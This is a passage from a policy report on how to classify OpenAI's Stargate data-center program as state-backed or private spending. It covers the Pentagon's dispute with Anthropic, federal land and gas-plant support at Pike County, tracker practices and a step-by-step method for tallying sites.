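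OpenAI got part of what it requested in its October 2025 letter to the White House, though perhaps not because it asked. Trump has since formally declared that transformers, transmission lines and similar equipment are essential to national defense, which makes them eligible for this money. Any benefit to Stargate would be indirect and shared with every other large buyer of electricity.

The amounts could become much larger, as the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for fiscal 2027. The Congressional Research Service lists chemicals, minerals and munitions among the main uses of that money, but not data centers. A sixth of it would be enough to make a one-gigawatt Stargate campus state-backed.

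### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to let the military use its AI model, Claude, without the company's restrictions. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if the company refused, Hegseth threatened either to cut ties and declare it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt Claude to the military's needs.

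Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile the two threats, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. The second threat was also legally uncertain. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual restrictions was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could answer that it had never sold such a product. An order to retrain the model would have been even harder to defend.

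Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the administration excluded the company instead of compelling it to comply. Over the next week, Trump and Hegseth labeled it a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these actions and calls the administration's record justifying them "slim."

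The courts have since split, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August the California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

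This is good evidence that officials will consider using the Defense Production Act against an AI company, but not that the act helped to build Stargate. Hegseth made the threat about a year and a half after construction began at Abilene. It was against a company that isn't part of Stargate, and it concerned how the military could use a model. There is no publicly known case of a similar order or threat being used to get a Stargate data center built.

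### Rivals still build separately

The Anthropic case is also evidence against consolidation. In AI 2027, the government gathers the trailing companies' computing power into one project. The administration instead pushed Anthropic, a leading developer, out of defense work and left it to compete with OpenAI everywhere else.

In 2024, Microsoft was expected to pay for the original Stargate. On the day of the 2025 announcement, it changed its agreement with OpenAI so that OpenAI could buy computing power from others whenever Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft is now developing the site next to Abilene for itself. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also have their own data centers and models.

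These companies do a lot of business with one another, and OpenAI rents computing power from both Amazon and Google. Each company keeps its own chips and can sell the capacity to someone else when a contract ends, even if the arrangement could look like a kind of pooling. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, officials have not merged any of the companies or moved chips from one to another.

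### Do the companies obey without orders?

All of this concerns formal control, but dependence might matter more. OpenAI and its partners need federal permits in Ohio. Their campus in the UAE needs American export licenses for its chips. SoftBank's largest project relies on a gas plant that Trump selected. Companies in this position might do what the president wants before anyone orders them to, and no board seat or contract would show his influence.

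The Anthropic case makes this argument much stronger. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who wrote that having a power available is sometimes "sufficient leverage" to get a result without using it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, thought that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). OpenAI was an obvious candidate to replace Anthropic, since Axios had reported in February that the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google about classified work.

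From outside, a company that obeys the government looks the same as one that simply agrees with it. Praise for the president proves little because a company gives up nothing by offering it. Better evidence would be an expensive decision that made little commercial sense, came soon after an official asked for it, and was not matched by companies that needed fewer government favors. For example, OpenAI might move a campus to a state the White House preferred, or reserve computing power for federal agencies at below-market prices. Internal emails or sworn testimony could also show why it did so.

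There are a few candidates so far:

- **The announcement.** Letting Trump take credit was a favor to him, but a cheap one.
- **The Ratepayer Protection Pledge.** Keeping it could be expensive. But OpenAI's main competitors signed too, and local anger over electricity bills gave them all a reason to.
- **Terms for military use.** Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic. This may well be a case of federal pressure, but it affected the use of models and not the construction of data centers.
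- **Pike County.** The government offered the site, so this is the likeliest case of federal influence over a Stargate location. But no evidence has emerged that officials told OpenAI to sign the lease.
- **The 5% stake.** Giving away $38 billion of shares would be very expensive, and The Irish Times linked the proposal to rising political pressure. Altman has also argued that public ownership is the best way to share the gains from AI, so he may have wanted it anyway.

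The government and AI companies also depend on each other. Before the February meeting, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now." Anthropic's refusal didn't cut it off from private money, since Broadcom guaranteed financing for it later in 2026. OpenAI might be less willing to risk a refusal, because it has larger commitments and more projects that need federal approval.

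Based on public evidence, federal pressure has probably affected how AI companies deal with the military and how OpenAI presents its projects to the president. There is no comparable evidence that officials have changed where Stargate builds, which chips it uses or who gets the computing power. If that changes, it will most likely be through the talks over a government stake, particularly if the government asks for voting rights or reserved capacity along with the shares.

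## How to record Stargate in a tally

A tally needs several rows for Stargate, because the money, the federal help and the control differ from campus to campus. Someone starting one today could fill in those rows in seven steps:

1. Choose the unit: the company (Stargate LLC), the program, or a single site.
2. Enter spent, committed and announced sums in separate columns.
3. Split each sum by payer, and keep foreign states apart from both the US government and private companies.
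4. Log government actions, such as leases, permits and guarantees, as dated events. Never enter them as dollars of investment.
5. Answer the six questions about who started the project, who pays, who bears the losses, who directs it, whether the government can compel anyone, and whether it has merged rivals.
6. Assign one of the four categories, with a confidence.
7. Write down what would change the category.

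The category comes near the end on purpose. Anyone who starts with "state" or "private" will be tempted to sort the money to match.

Government actions need their own column so that a loan guarantee isn't added to the loan it covers. If the Treasury guaranteed a $10 billion loan for a data center, adding the two would make the campus seem to have cost $20 billion. The log should still give the guaranteed amount, because it counts toward the one-tenth threshold for state backing. A federal grant, however, pays for construction, so it belongs in the payer columns.

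### Company, program or site

The amount recorded for Stargate depends on the unit. Stargate LLC has spent almost nothing, Abilene has cost about $31 billion, and the whole US program has cost somewhere between that and $100 billion. Each can fairly be called "Stargate," so a row that doesn't name its unit is close to useless.

The site is the best unit for the tally because outsiders can check a site against satellite images and permits, and because the most important federal help has gone to a particular place. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other (usually within 10 kilometers), share a hardware owner or operator, and run specialized AI hardware. By that definition, the Pike County data center is one site, even though part of it is on federal land, because SB Energy will operate all the buildings. The gas plant doesn't run AI hardware, so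 it needs its own row.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of site records covered 44% of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. Anyone comparing events with a scenario's world total will need a broader estimate, but can use the site records to work out who pays and who directs.

The other limitation is that a tally based on Epoch AI's estimates will lag the actual payments by months. Epoch AI put Abilene at 421 megawatts and $15.9 billion in early March 2026, and at 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion by November. The companies must have spent some of that $15 billion increase before March, because the four newest buildings already had roofs by then. The March estimate evidently left those buildings out because nobody had confirmed that they were running.

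### Three ways to enter $500 billion

Stargate's stated goal of $125 billion a year is about 0.41% of a $30.5 trillion economy, roughly the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. The choice of column therefore determines whether Stargate adds that much to the "US government" total or nothing.

| Entry | At the stated goal, per year | Money spent so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it as state spending | US government $125 billion (0.41% of GDP) | US government $17 to 53 billion (0.05 to 0.18%) |
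| None of it as state spending | Private $125 billion | Private $17 to 53 billion |
| Split by payer | US government 0, foreign states $1.75 billion, private $123.25 billion | US government 0, foreign states close to 0, private $17 to 53 billion |

The first row conflicts with federal spending records. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the US government's AI-related contracts, grants and similar agreements at about $5.9 billion in 2024 and $20.4 billion from 2013 through 2024. Adding $125 billion would increase federal AI spending 22-fold in a single year, which would require an appropriation that Congress has not made.

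Recording all of Stargate as private gets the federal outlay right, but it misclassifies MGX's state money and omits the fact that the government has leased land to one of the campuses.

The split entry fixes both problems, though the dollars barely change. MGX's reported $7 billion works out to $1.75 billion a year, or 0.006% of GDP. Most of the useful difference is in the log of government actions. Including the Ohio gas plant would raise the foreign state column to about $10 billion a year and the total to $133 billion. The plant is better left on its own row because it isn't a data center and almost all of its money has only been announced.

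The last column of the table is based on actual spending of $31 billion to $100 billion, spread over the roughly 22 months since the announcement. The true pace is slightly lower, because Crusoe began building at Abilene in mid-2024. Even the top of that range gives a share less than half the Manhattan Project's peak, and the bottom gives about a seventh of it. The popular comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore fails on size, regardless of who is paying.

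### Abilene and Pike County need different labels

In the table below, each dollar appears only once, at the furthest stage it has reached.

| Field | Abilene | Pike County data center | Pike County gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | About $31 billion | No published figure | No published figure |
| Committed but not known to be spent | Little | $1.5 billion from Nvidia, for shares in the whole of SB Energy | About $1.9 billion |
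| Only announced | None | About $250 billion, or over $500 billion with chips | About $31.4 billion |
| Who started it? | Companies | SB Energy, after a federal offer of land | Probably SoftBank and the US government |
| Who pays? | Oracle, the owners and JPMorgan | SB Energy, its lenders and OpenAI | Japan |
| Who bears the losses? | Oracle first, then the owners and JPMorgan | Nvidia up to its cap, then SB Energy and its lenders | Mainly Japan |
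| Who directs it? | Companies | SB Energy and OpenAI | US government, at least in part |
| Compulsion | None known | None known | Tariff pressure on Japan |
| Rivals merged | None | None | None |
| Federal actions to log | None specific to the site | Land lease (November 2025) and FAST-41 listing (June 2026) | Selection by the president (February 2026) |
| Category | Endorsed | Facilitated | US-directed, with foreign public funding |
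| Confidence | 80% | 85% | 60% |

The confidence figures are judgments, and another careful person's could easily differ by ten points. They are still worth recording because a percentage lets someone check later whether the tally keeper was overconfident.

Nearly all the doubt about Abilene is over whether an unpublicized federal permit would move the campus up to "facilitated." The chance that it is state-backed or mobilized is much smaller, perhaps 2%. Even the power equipment seems to have come through ordinary commercial deals. heise online reported that Crusoe and Lancium were relying on gas generators with backing from Chevron, and described private options on seven of GE Vernova's most powerful turbines. Buyers who could count on a federal priority order wouldn't need to pay for options.

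For the Pike County data center, the main risk is in the other direction, because the gas plant could end up selling it power below cost, which would be a hidden subsidy. The gas plant gets the lowest confidence because its ownership is unclear and nobody has published its terms for selling electricity.

The row for the whole Stargate program should give totals but no category, because the category would depend on whether campuses are weighted by operating or planned capacity. Abilene is the only campus running, so by operating capacity the entire program is only endorsed. By planned capacity, about half of it is facilitated, since Pike County's 10 gigawatts roughly match the seven earlier sites combined.

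### How existing trackers treat Stargate

The main trackers mostly avoid calling Stargate a government project, though the OECD is inconsistent.

Stanford HAI would add nothing to its public spending total for Stargate's data centers, because no federal agency has given them a contract or grant. Its timeline of major AI policy news in 2025 leaves out the White House announcement. Stanford HAI does mention OpenAI's Stargate in a passage on public-private partnerships, but the partnerships listed there are with other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, India and Norway.

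The same timeline includes the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific discovery with AI that Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it, and the AI Index notes that it has been compared to the Manhattan Project. It is a better example than Stargate of an AI effort that the US government itself started in 2025. It should have its own row, with separate entries for its money and its answers to the six questions.

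The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists Stargate as a US initiative in its database of AI policies, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator. A "national contact point," meaning a government's representative, added the entry on 28 April 2026. The entry names SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the funders. The only government role it describes is the launch at the White House alongside Trump.

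That entry fits poorly with the OECD's own rules. In 2023 guidance written for an earlier version of the database, the OECD asked mainly for government-led initiatives. It allowed others if the government took part and the entry explained how, but being present at an announcement is minimal participation.

Another part of the OECD classified the spending differently. Its *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) lists government investments, including the $52 billion CHIPS Act and the US government's purchase of 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but not Stargate. The list is only a sample, so the omission isn't conclusive. But the paper does list Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI among deals between companies.

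Epoch AI comes closest to the approach this report recommends. Its record for Abilene lists Oracle as the chip owner, OpenAI as the user and Stargate as the project in separate fields, so readers can see that the project's name is not the owner's. It has no field for government actions. Adding one would make little difference at Abilene but a lot in Pike County.

### Papers that call it sovereign, and papers that call it private

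Academic papers disagree more sharply. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) calls Stargate "the most ambitious sovereign compute investment to date" and names the US government as a collaborator alongside OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026) lists it under "National Programs" and credits the United States with launching it. The two papers share a theoretical framework, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions.

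On the other side, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes "a projected $500 billion in private investment." *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls Stargate "backed by tech giants and endorsed by President Trump." Within weeks of the launch, the political risk firm Oxford Analytica described it as a private consortium with strong federal support.

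#### The case for "state"

The best argument for the sovereign label is that a modern government might mobilize gradually, through partnerships. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists public-private partnerships among the possible routes to a US national project, along with nationalizing AI companies and creating a separate government effort. It also considers a project that starts as a partnership and later comes under fuller government control. Stargate has some features one might expect early in that process. The president announced it, its founders promised to protect national security, and in Ohio the government has supplied land and steered Japanese money to a power plant.

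This argument also covers projects that everyone calls private. Baciak and colleagues include in "sovereign" AI any computing infrastructure that stays under national or institutional jurisdiction. That definition fits Abilene, but it also fits every commercial data center in the United States, so it doesn't help determine who pays for a project or directs it.

A partnership also needs a government contribution. Shortly after the launch, Trump told reporters that the government was "not putting up" any money, according to Built In's *The Stargate Project*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that a successful national project would absorb friendly AI projects and block unauthorized ones, neither of which has happened.

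Stargate's pace is also no evidence of special federal help, because a rival campus in Indiana grew faster. Amazon began building there for Anthropic at about the same time as Crusoe began at Abilene. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Amazon's site passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, with five times the capacity Stargate had then. Epoch AI's figure of 421 megawatts for Stargate that month implies a smaller gap, but Amazon was still well ahead. This doesn't rule out mobilization, since state projects can be slow too.

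#### The case for "private"

The evidence better supports classifying Stargate as private spending, because companies and their lenders have paid for the buildings and chips, would bear any losses, and make the decisions. That evidence is very strong for Abilene.

Most papers that use the label "private and endorsed" date from 2025, before OpenAI agreed to lease the campus in Pike County, Ohio. The label described the US program well then, but in Pike County it leaves out a federal lease and a power plant whose funding the president arranged. A tally that takes the label from a 2025 paper should also include the paper's date.

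Oxford Analytica also thought it highly likely that Stargate's data centers would eventually serve military and national security customers. The label can stay if agencies buy computing power at the market price like other customers, but it would have to change if they could reserve capacity and displace OpenAI's other users.

### What the label changes in a takeoff model

A model that uses only total investment will give the same forecast under either label. The label matters when estimating how high spending can go, how fast it can rise, and how much of the computing power ends up in one project.

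People have repeatedly set the limit on private AI spending too low. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) judged an AI effort 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects to be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the cost of some corporate megaprojects, such as oil fields and gas terminals, at $20 billion to $50 billion. Abilene alone is in that range, and the Stargate program as a whole is probably already beyond it. In August 2026, Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

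Suppose a modeler caps private AI investment at 5% of GDP, the top of the range Goldman Sachs gives for earlier technologies, and state-mobilized investment at 10%, similar to the emergency spending of 2020. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment at 1.8% of GDP for 2026. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach 5% in about two years and 10% in a little over three. The two ceilings would therefore give the same forecast until about mid-2028 and very different forecasts after that.

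A mobilized government could use priority orders to get turbines and transformers sooner, so a modeler who labels Stargate "state" may add a speed-up to the existing trend. That risks counting the same growth twice, because the recent data already include the effect of any help Stargate has had. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Abilene was under construction for that whole period. Only a break in the trend would justify an extra adjustment.

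**Consolidation** is where a wrong label does the most damage today. Epoch AI estimates that pooling the companies' chips would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year. If a modeler assumes that Stargate came with a merger, the forecast for the most capable model will be about a year too early, even if all the investment figures are correct.

A modeler who isn't sure can run the forecast with and without consolidation and weight the results by the recorded confidence. The version with consolidation should get very little weight for now, because there is a 2% chance that Abilene is state-backed or mobilized and no sign of a merger.

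### Common errors

The error of **counting pledges as outlays** usually shows up as a round number that jumps on the day of a press release and then stays flat while the buildings go up. It often begins with a loose use of "commitment." The OECD's database and Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) both use that word for the $500 billion, although the partners originally said only that they intended to invest it. Sharma adds that Stargate later shifted partly toward leasing, which makes the original figure even less reliable as a measure of what the partners themselves will spend on construction.

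**Japanese funding counted twice.** The $33.3 billion for the Ohio gas plant is part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States, so a tally with separate rows for the trade deal and the plant counts it twice. The money is also counted twice if one person enters it as Japanese funding and another enters it as a federal grant because SB Energy described the plant as having been "awarded funding" by the Commerce Department. In both cases the payer columns will add up to more than the project costs. Adding Japan's whole promise to Stargate's $500 billion goal would overstate the program even more, putting it at over $1 trillion.

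Someone who mistakes the Stargate brand for a company will credit Stargate LLC with Abilene, or SoftBank with a campus that Oracle and Crusoe paid for. A quick way to catch this mistake is to check which company's name is on the lease or the loan.

The Stargate name is also used in more than one country. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes "Stargate" as a 1-gigawatt cluster developed by the UAE government and OpenAI, which is true of the campus in Abu Dhabi. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reasonably lists Stargate UAE among that country's sovereign AI programs. A hurried researcher could find either source and conclude that Stargate has a government partner, without noticing that the government is the UAE's. Every row in the tally should therefore name a country.

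An entry **mistakes size for state control** if its only evidence of a government role is a comparison with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. This inference was understandable in 2020, when *Roadmap to a Roadmap* expected that only a few of the world's wealthiest states could afford something so large. Private companies have since shown that they can, so the inference no longer holds. Sharma compares sizes without making this mistake. He finds that the combined AI buildout exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of either program, but he still describes Stargate as a group of companies.

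### What would force a new classification

The final step is to decide in advance which events would change a category. This makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient event later.

| Event | New entry |
|---|---|
| Federal grants, loans or guarantees reach a tenth of a site's cost, which is about $3.1 billion at Abilene and $25 billion to $50 billion for the Pike County data center | State-backed |
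| The gas plant sells power to the data center so cheaply that the US share of the discount reaches the same threshold | State-backed |
| Officials order suppliers to serve a Stargate site first | Compulsion, and mobilized if officials also direct the site and commit large public resources |
| The government gets voting control of OpenAI, or the right to take over its computing capacity | Direction, and mobilized if compulsion and large public resources come with it |
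| Officials move a rival's chips or staff into Stargate | Consolidation, and probably a national project |

Some events will make headlines without changing the classification. Abilene would still count as "endorsed" after another White House ceremony, a larger investment target, a Pentagon purchase at the market price, or a gift of OpenAI shares to the government without special voting rights.

Contract terms deserve more attention because they could change the answer to "who directs it?" *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points to new federal purchasing standards that require that the government get irrevocable rights to use the AI it buys. Those rights cover AI products, not data centers. If similar terms ever covered computing power, an agency could gain a lasting claim on a campus without paying to build it.

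Compulsion would probably leave a public record if a company resisted. When the administration blacklisted Anthropic, the company sued, and its complaint named seventeen federal departments and agencies besides the Defense Department. A company that gave in quietly would be much harder to spot, so "none known" is a better entry than "none" in the compulsion row.

A project's category can also go down, or the project may no longer exist. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that Stargate's plans could change even after construction had begun, as they did when OpenAI pulled out of the Abilene expansion. If SB Energy never builds on the federal land, the lease should stay in the log, but it would no longer be much evidence about the data center.

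Pike County has the most pending decisions, so its rows need the most frequent review. The decision to watch most closely is whether Nvidia will guarantee the other eight buildings, since a refusal could lead to a request for federal credit support.
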